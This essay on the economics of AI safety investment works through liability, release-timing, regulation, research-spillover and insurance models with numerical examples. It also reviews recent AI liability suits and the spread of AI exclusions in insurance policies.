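# Do AI Firms Invest Too Little in Safety and Too Much in Risky Projects?

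## What the question asks and how under-investment is measured

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They also invest in keeping those models from doing harm. This safety investment includes staff who test for dangerous behaviour, filters that block misuse, computing power for safety research, and sometimes months of delay before a release. Economists usually say a firm under-invests in safety when one more dollar of safety spending would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone and not only to the firm. The question also concerns risk-taking. A firm may choose research or products with a wider range of possible outcomes, including harmful ones, than an alternative available to it.

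### Why firms make safe products

Most firms have reasons to make safe products even if their managers care only about profit. Customers avoid products they believe are dangerous, courts order firms to compensate people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards for drugs, food, cars and many other products.

Customers can put strong pressure on firms to make safe products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules of the painkiller. It recovered only to 24% after the manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Safety can also earn firms money directly, as with Volvo, which charges a premium for its cars, apparently because buyers trust them in a crash. If buyers knew every risk, they would need no law to protect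 them. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a chainsaw guard costs 25 dollars and prevents 100 dollars of injuries. Informed buyers would pay the extra 25 dollars, so the manufacturer would fit the guard.

This check weakens when harm is rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. It fails altogether when the victims do no business with the firm, like fishermen after an oil spill, so they have no purchases to withhold.

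### Why the same reasons may be weaker for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies face all three incentives but in a weaker form. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine-learning model, just as they cannot judge aviation software, so they cannot offer less for a riskier one. The developer may misjudge the risk too, since nobody can list every input a model will receive or fully explain its outputs. Much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. For example, when a court buys biased software to help decide who waits for trial in jail, the accused are harmed. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that holding any one company responsible would be difficult, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what a company or its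 insurer can pay. There was also little regulation aimed at AI in 2019, and companies could relocate to escape it.

They argue that competition makes the problem worse. A company that fears coming second has a reason to reduce safety work to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to sell untested pills. Askell and colleagues consider this objection and reply that regulation, liability and customers already make firms in older industries bear more of the cost of failure. That seems right, but it means that competition alone does not set AI apart. The argument depends on how much of the harm the developer escapes paying for, which can change as the law and the market change. Their point about buyers also has limits. Polinsky and Shavell expect the press and regulators to publicise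 the dangers of widely sold products, and large firms with many product lines to guard their reputations closely. The best-known AI developers fit that description, at least for failures that people can see.

The law has changed since 2019. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and South Korea and California have since introduced their own requirements. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge it too early to tell in detail how such rules will affect what firms do. In discussing market failures, they write that the amount of risk reduction companies have reason to undertake may differ from the amount that would be best for society. They give several reasons. Harms can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the victims may be third parties, such as people whose faces appear in sexual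 images made without their consent. Rivals can gain market share while a careful firm tests, and it is unclear how liability law applies.

These are reasons to expect a gap, but none of them measures one. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and research in other fields.

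### Moderate assumptions

Much of the argument over AI companies involves far larger stakes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgments of 272 experts, an anonymous participant argued that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy, but that such AI might also cause human extinction, after which nobody would hold them liable. Under-investment in safety follows almost immediately from those premises. It is less clear whether companies under-invest when courts and customers could still respond to an accident.

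"Moderate assumptions" here means that AI is an important commercial technology, that its failures cause bounded and mostly reversible harm, and that firms expect to stay in business afterwards. Bounded harm can still be grave. A model might expose millions of medical records, help criminals defraud pensioners or shut down a payment network for a day, and the losses might run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Expecting to stay in business matters because a firm that plans to be selling models in five years has to care about its future customers, lawsuits and regulators.

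The assumptions exclude extinction and any permanent loss of human control. They also exclude two other outcomes covered in *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide to research topics: the lasting imposition of one group's values on everyone else, and a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Finally, they exclude sudden leaps in capability. Askell and colleagues treat these separately because a company that jumps years ahead of its rivals might have little to fear from customers or courts.

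None of this is a forecast. A reader who thinks catastrophe is likely can accept an argument based on moderate assumptions and still object that it leaves out most of the expected harm.

### Spending, timing and choice of project

A firm decides how much to spend on safety, when to release a model and which projects to pursue. It can get one of these decisions right and another wrong. Askell and colleagues' definition of responsible development covers all three, including testing a system, delaying its release until the evidence is good enough, and abandoning research that cannot meet a high standard of safety.

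Spending on safety lowers the chance of an accident from a given product. Delay can do the same by allowing more tests, but how much a firm loses by waiting depends on the competition. Three extra months might cost little in salaries but lose the firm many customers if a rival is about to release something similar. The choice of project determines how much danger there is to manage. A firm that builds an AI agent that can move money between bank accounts may take more risk than one that builds a writing assistant, even if the first spends heavily on safety and the second spends very little. Turning down a project can also cost a firm revenue. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system on civil-liberties grounds.

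### The basic model

The usual model of safety spending comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a compact version and credits the main result to Brown (1973). Let s be the amount a firm spends on safety and p(s) the chance of an accident. Each extra dollar lowers that chance, but by less than the dollar before. If an accident happens, everyone together loses D, the social harm. The firm loses L, the private loss, made up of compensation, lost customers and damage to its own business.

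The best level of spending for society minimises the cost of safety plus the expected harm:

s + p(s)D

A firm that cares only about profit minimises its own version of the same sum:

s + p(s)L

If L equals D, the two problems are identical and the firm chooses the social optimum without further pressure. Brown showed this for strict liability, under which an injurer always pays for the whole harm. If L is smaller than D, the firm spends too little on safety.

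An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let p(s) = 0.2·exp(−s/10), with s in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing faces a 20% chance of an accident, and each additional $10 million cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. Let D be $500 million and L be $100 million.

At the social optimum, the last million spent prevents exactly one million of expected harm. An extra million lowers the chance of an accident by about 0.02·exp(−s/10). Multiplying this by 500 gives the expected harm prevented, 10·exp(−s/10), which equals 1 when s = 10·ln 10, or about 23.0. The firm multiplies by 100 instead and gets 2·exp(−s/10), which equals 1 when s = 10·ln 2, or about 6.9.

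| Millions of dollars, except the chance of an accident | Social optimum | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| Chance of an accident | 2% | 10% |
| Expected harm to everyone | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Total social cost | 33.0 | 56.9 |
| Firm's own total cost | 25.0 | 16.9 |

The firm saves about $8 million by stopping its safety spending early, but this raises the total cost to society by about $24 million. At the point where the firm stops, one more dollar of safety spending would save it one dollar and save society as a whole, including the firm, five dollars.

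The model is deliberately simple. It assumes the firm is risk-neutral and leaves out what users could do to protect themselves. Shavell notes that the result still holds when there are several kinds of precaution or when accidents can vary in size.

In *liability for accidents*, a later dictionary entry, Shavell (2008) explains how a legal rule can produce the right spending on safety and still encourage too much risky activity. Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the court requires 23.0 million dollars of safety spending in the example above. The firm spends exactly that much and pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Launching the product costs the firm 23.0 million, but the full social cost, including those accidents, is 33.0 million. If the product is worth 28 million dollars and the firm earns all of that value,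 it will launch the product and leave society 5 million worse off. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care.

### Why low spending is not enough

Under-investment is a gap between two optimal levels of spending, so a small safety budget does not prove it. If better techniques made each safety dollar in the example five times as effective, p(s) would become 0.2·exp(−s/2), and the social optimum would fall to about 7.8 million dollars, with a 0.4% chance of an accident. That same budget would be far too small with the old techniques.

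A large budget proves just as little. If D and L both grow tenfold, as might happen when a firm's models spread through the economy, the firm spends about 30 million dollars, more than four times as much as before, but the social optimum rises to about 46 million. The shortfall is still 16 million dollars, because in this example it depends only on the ratio of D to L. A firm can also spend too much. Some of what it loses after an accident is business that moves to a rival, which is no loss to society, and if L exceeds D for this reason, the firm will overspend.

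A firm can also invest too little in safety when D and L are equal. Suppose it must pay the full 500 million dollars but believes the chance of an accident without precautions is 10% when it is actually 20%. It will spend about 16 million dollars instead of 23 million. Askell and colleagues worried about this kind of overconfidence, and heavier damages alone would be an awkward way to correct it.

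Whether firms invest too little also depends on the standard used. Arguments about racing often compare competing firms' choices with those that would maximise their combined profit. This joint-profit benchmark isolates the effect of competition, but it may itself fall short of the social optimum. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out both standards for a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. In this market, competition generally leads the product builders to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the model supplier may invest too little by either standard.

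Measuring the gap directly would require estimates of D, L and how much risk each dollar spent on safety removes. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence is still lacking on how severe and common emerging risks are, and on how far safeguards reduce them in real use. Most of the case for under-investment is therefore indirect, and depends on reasons to expect L to be smaller than D.

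## Harms and benefits that fall outside the firm

The comparison of D and L includes only harm. But a firm that holds back a useful product also makes other people worse off, because customers usually value what they buy at more than its price. Suppose a bookkeeper would pay up to $60 a month for access to an AI model but pays only $20, and the developer spends $5 a month to provide it. The developer makes $15 and the bookkeeper gains $40 of value. Other people may gain too, such as clients who get their accounts sooner. The developer's profit doesn't include the gains to the bookkeeper or the clients. A firm deciding when to release a product therefore ignores part of the benefit as well as part of the harm, and it can release too late or too early.

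### Release now or test first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out when the two omissions cancel. Their simplest model has one developer and two periods. The technology is unsafe with probability λ. If it is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 in each period it sells, and consumers get a further benefit C that the firm cannot charge for. If it is unsafe, it causes harm as soon as the firm releases it. Society as a whole loses D, of which the firm bears L. All amounts are in units of one period's profit, so D = 20 means a harm equal to twenty periods of profit.

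The firm can release the product in the first period. This reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe product before the second period. Or the firm can wait and run a beta test, a trial before general release. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, and it detects an unsafe one with probability β. The second period counts δ times as much as the first.

Immediate release gives the firm an expected profit of

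(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

Waiting, and then releasing only if the test finds nothing wrong, gives

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

By waiting, the firm gives up a period of profit if the technology is safe, but it reduces the chance of causing harm. Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that the firm prefers immediate release when

(1 − λ) > λL[1 − δ(1 − β)]

Society gains 1 + C from a safe product instead of 1, and loses D from an unsafe one instead of L. It therefore prefers immediate release when

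(1 − λ)(1 + C) > λD[1 − δ(1 − β)]

Dividing both sides by 1 + C gives the firm's condition again, with D/(1 + C) in place of L. The firm and society agree at every level of risk only when

L = D/(1 + C)

If L is below this level, the firm releases some products it should have tested, and if L is above it, the firm tests some products that people would be better off having now. The same formula applies to the choice between testing a product and abandoning it.

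The table gives the chance of being unsafe at which each decision changes. It assumes that D = 20, L = 10, both periods count equally, and the test catches 80% of unsafe products.

| Uncharged benefit C | L needed for agreement | Firm releases at once below | Society would release at once below | Firm abandons above | Society would abandon above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 33.3% | 27.3% |
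| 1 | 10 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The firm makes the same choices in all three rows because C does not affect its own payoff. At C = 1, those choices are also best for society. At C = 0.5, the firm releases too readily. If the chance of harm is 10%, for example, it releases at once because it expects 0.8 from doing so and 0.7 from waiting, but society would get 0.7 from immediate release and 0.95 from waiting. At C = 3, the firm is too cautious. If the chance of harm is 15%, it waits, although immediate release would be worth 3.8 to society and waiting 2.8.

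Making a firm pay for all the harm it causes can therefore delay useful products. At C = 1, a firm that had to pay the full 20 would release at once only if the chance of harm were below 5.9%, about half the threshold that is best for society. The accident-law rule that L should equal D holds when C is zero, meaning the firm collects the whole benefit of its product.

Low liability can still be harmful when customers benefit greatly, because the formula concerns timing, and Choi and colleagues leave safety spending out of their model. In the earlier spending example, D was $500 million. If customers' uncharged benefit equalled the firm's profit, the formula would set L at $250 million, and the firm would spend about $16 million on safety. The best amount would still be at least $23 million, because a filter that stops an accident prevents the whole harm, however much customers like the product.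 One level of liability therefore cannot correct both timing and safety spending. Full liability combined with a subsidy equal to C could correct both in theory, though a government would have to estimate C.

The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. If an unsafe product stays in use and does the same harm in both periods, the firm in the example will release immediately only when the chance of harm is below 5.3%. Society's limits also fall, but the formula for L stays the same.

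The size of C is an empirical question, and it will differ between AI products. A cheap general assistant may give its users benefits worth many times what the developer earns. A tool for writing advertisements may mostly move sales from one shop to another, in which case the buyer's gain overstates society's. The formula also adds up dollars regardless of who receives them, so a loss to defrauded pensioners can be offset by a larger gain to office workers. Finally, the formula is designed for a single firm. With two firms, it aligns their joint profit with society's interest, but each may still want to release before the other.

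### Is the problem externalities or ignorance?

People who argue that AI firms underinvest in safety often mention only the harm. Barnes (2024), in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a report by Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. The report compared AI developers to chemical companies that pollute rivers. It argued that developers are likely to underinvest in safety because they collect the profits while society bears the harm, and because competition makes them cut corners.

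Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnes had posted the summary. Barnett wrote that AI, like any technology, has harmful externalities, and is unusual only in that both its good and bad effects will be large. He argued that the main risk comes instead from a "knowledge problem", meaning that nobody can easily predict what will happen when people use AI widely for a long time. Developers may therefore act unwisely out of ignorance, even if they have no incentive to act irresponsibly.

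The formula supports part of this, since a large D need not make firms reckless if C is also large. But ordinary externalities can cause under-investment too. Factories, for example, pollute rivers too much when nobody makes them pay or stop. Whether AI firms under-invest depends on how close L is to the level the formula requires, which the comparison with other technologies does not show.

Barnett also pointed out that developers would die too in an extinction caused by AI, so fully informed developers might have no reason to race. When the harm is smaller, sharing it does little to restrain the person who causes it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* explains that most of the harm still falls on others, a reason that does not depend on extinction. For example, a developer who is one of a million people equally exposed to a wave of AI-assisted fraud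 bears a millionth of the loss and keeps all of the profit.

A firm's ignorance about safety creates a gap between the firm and society only if the firm has the odds wrong. The developer in Choi and colleagues' model does not know whether its technology is safe, but it knows the odds, so it still makes the right choice if L is right. A firm that has the odds wrong can make a bad choice even when it bears every cost, as the overconfident firm did in the earlier spending example.

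A developer's knowledge also depends on how much it is willing to spend on finding out. In the first row of the table, where the chance of harm is 10%, the firm could have run a test to learn more before exposing the public. It chose to learn by releasing the product because others would bear half of the damage. The incentives that Barnett thinks less important may therefore cause some of the ignorance that worries Barnett.

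In *AI Governance*, an essay on how humanity should manage the arrival of advanced AI, Dafoe (2020) argued that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners when safety comes at the expense of performance. A reader replied that competition often has no such effect, since carmakers and makers of baby products advertise their safety because customers will pay for it. The reader agreed that competition would reduce AI safety, but only because an unsafe AI would harm third parties, and saw no great problem if it endangered only its developers and their customers.

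This reply emphasises externalities, while Barnett emphasises ignorance. It works best for harms that customers can recognise. A developer will lose a client if its AI agent deletes that client's files, but a criminal who uses a voice generator to impersonate someone's grandson may be completely satisfied with the product. Dafoe responded that contestants can take too much risk even when they endanger only themselves. Dafoe compared this to an auction in which even the losers pay, where bidders collectively waste money by raising their bids to keep up with each other. This case also involves an externality, since whatever raises one firm's chance of winning lowers another's, but the firms harmed are rivals.

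The two views call for different policies. Barnett suggested taxing AI development, or regulating it to similar effect, if it harms outsiders more than it benefits them. If the problem is ignorance, the remedy is to investigate how AI is likely to develop and affect the world. The reader's reply to Dafoe implies that governments should hold developers responsible for harm to third parties, and that limiting competition would not address the problem where customers can judge safety for themselves.

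### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

The standard remedy for harm to outsiders is a Pigouvian tax. The government charges a firm for the damage it does to others, so that the firm weighs that damage like any other cost. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this can fail when the developer and the regulator hold different beliefs about the risk.

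They also study one developer over two periods. Households that buy the product benefit from it, but their use may harm everyone else. The developer charges the highest price a household will pay, so it collects the whole benefit and C is zero. This assumption removes one of the two externalities, which helps explain why the unregulated developer in their model releases too much and never too little.

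A hypothetical example shows where the tax goes wrong. A licence sells for $30 and costs nothing to supply. The product causes outsiders either no harm or $100 of harm per user, and a trial with a limited number of users can reveal which. The regulator thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so it expects $50 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it expects $10.

Suppose the regulator bills the developer for harm after it occurs. If both had the same beliefs, this would work perfectly, because the developer's expected profit would equal the expected gain to society. But this developer expects to pay $10 per user in damages and make a profit of $20 on each licence, so it sells to everyone. The regulator estimates that society loses $20 on each licence.

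The regulator could instead charge $50 per user in advance, its own estimate of the harm. The developer would then lose $20 per user, so it would have no reason to sell to everyone at once. But its optimism would still lead it to run too large a trial. Each trial user would cost the developer $20, which is also the regulator's estimate of the cost to society. The developer, however, sees a 90% chance that the trial will clear the product for general sale, while the regulator sees a 50% chance, so the developer values the trial 1.8 times as highly. If doubling the chance of a clear result takes four times as many users, the developer will enroll about 3.2 times as many users as the regulator would, exposing more people to possible harm.

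The regulator could correct this with a surcharge on optimistic developers, but it cannot see what a developer believes. Asking developers would not help, because they could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. A single rate would suit the average developer and leave the rest with trials that are too large or too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy that directly controls the number of users. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a trial of a certain size. Once the results are in, it approves the product for general sale or orders the developer to withdraw it. An optimistic developer will enroll as many users as the limit allows, so the regulator does not need to know how optimistic the developer is. For cases in which testing is cheap, an earlier version of the analysis, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles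 and Guerreiro, 2023), instead combined mandatory testing with liability for harm.

The newer result depends on strong assumptions: no developer worries about the risk more than society does, everyone sees the trial's results, and the regulator's beliefs define what is best. If the regulator's fears are exaggerated, the scheme will keep useful products off the market, and a developer with better information cannot overrule it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes or liability work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little. They see the United States' reliance on lawsuits after the event as suited to that situation, and the European Union's bans and supervised trials as suited to the opposite one.

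More than 50 financial regulators already use a similar procedure, Guerreiro and colleagues report. In these "sandboxes", which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015, firms try out products on a limited number of users. AI developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave restricted access to Claude Mythos under the name Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the trials in their model. In that model, an unregulated developer holds a trial only if it expects to suffer more from the harm than it would earn from sales. If the model fits this case, Anthropic either had a lot to lose from the harm or cared about more than profit.

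Such trials address both of Barnett's problems, since they produce knowledge and limit harm in the meantime. They are less useful for the effects Barnett had most in mind, which appear only after years of wide use. A regulator can learn from a trial of a few months that criminals are misusing a model, but can learn little about whether a generation of students has stopped learning to write.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

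A trial gives a developer information about one product, but much safety research produces methods that work on many, such as a better way to train a model to refuse requests for malicious software. Once a firm publishes such a method, or the researchers who know it move to a competitor, rivals can use it for far less than it cost to discover, so the firm that paid for the research gets only part of its value.

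This would cause under-investment even if every firm paid for all the harm it caused. Suppose there are four firms like the one in the earlier spending example, and one of them could discover a technique that makes each safety dollar five times as effective. If each firm bears the full $500 million loss from an accident, the technique saves each one about $23 million in safety spending and expected harm, or about $93 million across all four. But a firm that counts only its own savings will not spend more than about $23 million on the discovery, so it will not fund a $30 million research project.

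The gap is wider if the firms bear only $100 million of the loss. The technique is then worth about $10 million to each firm and about $169 million to society. With the technique, each firm would cut its safety budget from $6.9 million to $4.6 million, and its chance of an accident would fall from 10% to 2%.

Some safety work lacks this property. A team that monitors customer accounts for fraud protects its own firm's product, and a rival cannot copy its work. The argument therefore predicts the greatest shortage in general methods and basic understanding of how models behave. It also applies to the research Barnett recommends. A study of how AI will change society over several decades might help every developer and government, but the firm that paid for it could charge almost none of them.

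A firm might try to sell a technique to its rivals, but they would want to see how it worked before they paid, and once they had seen it they might not need to pay. The four firms could also split the cost of the $30 million project. Even a firm that bore only $100 million of the loss from an accident would gain by joining, since it would pay $7.5 million and save about $10 million. But it would do better still if the other three paid and it copied the result, so a joint project needs a way to hold its members to the agreement.

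A firm that discovers a safety technique can profit from giving it to rivals for free, because an accident at one developer may frighten customers away from all of them or bring in stricter rules for the whole industry. Suppose a rival's accident would cost the discovering firm $20 million, and giving the rival the technique lowers the chance of that accident by eight percentage points. Sharing then saves the firm an expected $1.6 million, so it will share if doing so costs it less than that.

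Whether a firm publishes a safety technique depends largely on whether customers choose between models on safety. If they do not, the firm gives up little by publishing, and it may gain a reputation that helps it recruit researchers. If they do, publishing gives away a selling point. Demand for safety can thus encourage a firm to make discoveries but discourage it from sharing them. The firm will also be less willing to share if a rival's accident would send it the rival's customers, because it would then profit from an accident it could have helped to prevent. If the technique also makes models more useful, the firm has another reason not to share it, since doing so would help the rival build a better product.

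Firms may be just as reluctant to share warnings. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer's test results remain private, while a release shows everyone whether the product is safe. If two developers have built on similar designs, a failed test of one product is evidence that the other is dangerous too. The developer that ran the test can withdraw its own product without warning its rival, which would then learn of the danger only through a public release.

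Secrecy can impose large losses on everyone else. If exclusive use of the technique in the example brought its discoverer $3 million in extra profit, the firm would keep it secret, because sharing it would be worth only $1.6 million to the firm. Society would then lose about $42 million in avoidable harm and safety spending for each rival that went without the technique. A government that knew the technique existed could pay the firm several times its lost profit to publish it and still leave society better off.

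## Liability, insurance and firms that cannot pay

In the earlier spending example, an accident costs society $500 million but costs the firm that causes it only $100 million. Courts can narrow this gap by ordering firms to compensate the people they harm. Under strict liability, a firm must pay however careful it was, while under negligence it must pay only if it was less careful than the court's standard requires. Either rule leads the firm to spend $23.0 million on safety, the best amount for society, provided the firm expects to pay for the whole loss whenever it is liable and, under negligence, the court sets the right standard.

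A firm may expect to pay for less than the full harm it causes. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to the firm, courts may refuse to compensate that kind of harm, or the damages may exceed the firm's assets.

### Harm that nobody traces to the firm

Someone who loses their savings to a caller with a cloned voice may never learn which company's software produced the voice. Even a victim who knows can struggle to prove that the product caused the harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied in a court filing that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it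 of suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The court in that case has a written record of the conversations, but victims of voice fraud usually have no record of their calls.

If victims trace only half of all accidents to the firm and it loses no customers, it expects to pay $250 million per accident instead of $500 million, and it spends $16.1 million on safety. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages in the cases that victims do trace, but only if the firm could pay $1 billion. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing the "disappearing defendant" from the "judgment proof injurer", which earlier writers treated as the same thing. The distinction matters for policy because higher damages make a firm that often escapes detection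 more careful but have no effect on a firm that already cannot pay.

### Harm that courts do not compensate

Some victims have no legal claim even when they can identify the firm responsible. If a faulty AI agent shuts down a payment network for a day, shops across the country lose sales, but American and English courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses for those with no prior relationship to the firm.

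Askell and colleagues give the example of a government using facial recognition to suppress political speech. The developer might prefer to build in safeguards, but if no regulation forbids the misuse and nobody can hold the developer liable for it, the safeguards may cost the company more than they save. They report that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition for this reason. If courts compensated only half of the $500 million loss in the spending example, the firm would again spend $16.1 million.

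### Harm larger than the firm's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when those who cause harm cannot pay for it. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

Suppose the firm in the spending example has $100 million to pay claims, separate from its safety budget. The table shows its choices under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

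| Accidents traced | Firm's assets | Expected payment per accident | Safety spending | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 or more | 500 | 23.0 | 2% |
| Half | 500 or more | 250 | 16.1 | 4% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 6.9 | 10% |
| Half | 100 | 50 | 0 | 20% |

When victims trace half of the accidents and the firm has only $100 million, its best choice is to spend nothing on safety. The first dollar would prevent ten dollars of expected harm to society but save the firm exactly one dollar in expected payments, and each further dollar would save it less. If the safety budget comes out of the same $100 million, the firm spends about $0.9 million on safety. Victims can no longer claim the money it spends, which makes safety a little cheaper for the firm.

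A shortage of assets also affects which products a firm launches. The firm that spends nothing on safety expects to pay $10 million in compensation, so it will launch a product worth $11 million even though the expected harm to society is $100 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

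Firms with few assets also have a cost advantage. If victims can trace every accident to the firm responsible, safety and expected compensation together cost a rich firm $33.0 million, but a firm with $100 million in assets only $16.9 million. Strict liability can therefore shift production of a dangerous product to the firms least able to pay for the damage.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a firm that meets the required standard pays no compensation. If victims can trace every accident to the firm that caused it and the court requires $23.0 million of safety spending, a firm with $100 million will ignore the standard, because ignoring it costs the firm only $16.9 million. Any firm with more than about $184 million will comply, whereas under strict liability only a firm with at least $500 million would take the same care. But negligence doesn't always have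 this advantage. A later analysis, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care when precautions cost money, as most AI safety work does.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

A government can require firms to insure against the harm they may cause. Suppose the firm with $100 million must buy cover for the full $500 million, victims trace every accident, and the insurer can see how much the firm spends on safety. An insurer that charges what it expects to pay out sets the premium at $100 million if the firm spends nothing on safety and $10 million if it spends $23.0 million. Because the premium reflects the whole harm, the firm spends $23.0 million. Safety and insurance together cost it $33.0 million, which is also the cost to society, so it launches the product only if the product is worth more than that.

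If the insurer cannot see the firm's safety work, requiring insurance cuts the firm's safety spending from $6.9 million to nothing, because the insurer pays for any accident and the premium stays the same whatever the firm does. An insurer that foresees this will charge $100 million, which is everything the firm has.

Shavell observes that an insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but not how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. AI safety work includes both kinds of precaution. An insurer can confirm that an AI agent needs human approval for payments above $1,000, but will find it much harder to judge whether the developer's testers searched thoroughly for dangerous behaviour.

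Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it. If the firm with $100 million bought full cover, four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Instead of requiring insurance, the government could bar firms with too few assets from operating. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that well-chosen insurance requirements work better than asset requirements when insurers can observe how careful firms are, but may work worse when they cannot. An asset requirement does not make the firms that meet it less careful, but it can exclude useful firms. In the 1986 paper, Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected damage is only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement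 would exclude owners with less, even if they were willing to pay $100,000 to cover the expected damage.

Another remedy is to make a richer company liable for the harm an injurer causes. For example, a large AI developer might have to pay for harm done by start-ups that build products on its model. Shavell notes that this reduces risk only to the extent that the richer party can control the injurer. A developer can monitor start-ups and cut off reckless ones if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the model's weights.

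### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have responded to AI largely by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI.

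In July 2026, Verisk did not know how many insurers were adopting its AI exclusions. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

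These policies are sold mainly to businesses that use AI, and exclusions may not make those businesses less careful. A policy that does not mention AI may cover it by default, even though the insurer has not charged for the risk. The business then pays the same premium however it uses AI, and in Shavell's model, firms insured on those terms take no care. An exclusion puts the business's own money at risk, which should make a business with large assets more careful, but the victims of a business with few assets may go unpaid.

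Some insurers sell separate AI policies. One specialist, Armilla AI, offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation, according to the blog Smart Insurance AI's *AI Exclusions in Liability Insurance* (2026). That is a twentieth of the loss in the spending example. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought such policies. Kenneally has an interest in the matter, as head of a company that aims to give insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk. Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, which suggests that insurers cannot simply reuse the checks they developed for hacking.

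Insurers faced a similar problem with cyber policies in the 2010s. According to Semafor, they lost heavily, then raised premiums, narrowed coverage and built better models of the risk. The same may happen with AI, though a single flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

AI developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering paying claims out of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. A developer that insures itself in this way has as much reason to be careful as one with a perfectly priced policy, provided it can pay for the whole loss. It also knows more about its own safety work than an insurer would.

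Self-insurance has limits too, because a loss too large for the insurance industry could also be too large for any developer. In the October 2026 prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the entire industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### Lawsuits, settlements and new laws

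The Raine case is one of several product liability suits against OpenAI that California courts are handling together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it with others from San Francisco and Los Angeles. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026, and that the litigation also names Microsoft as a defendant.

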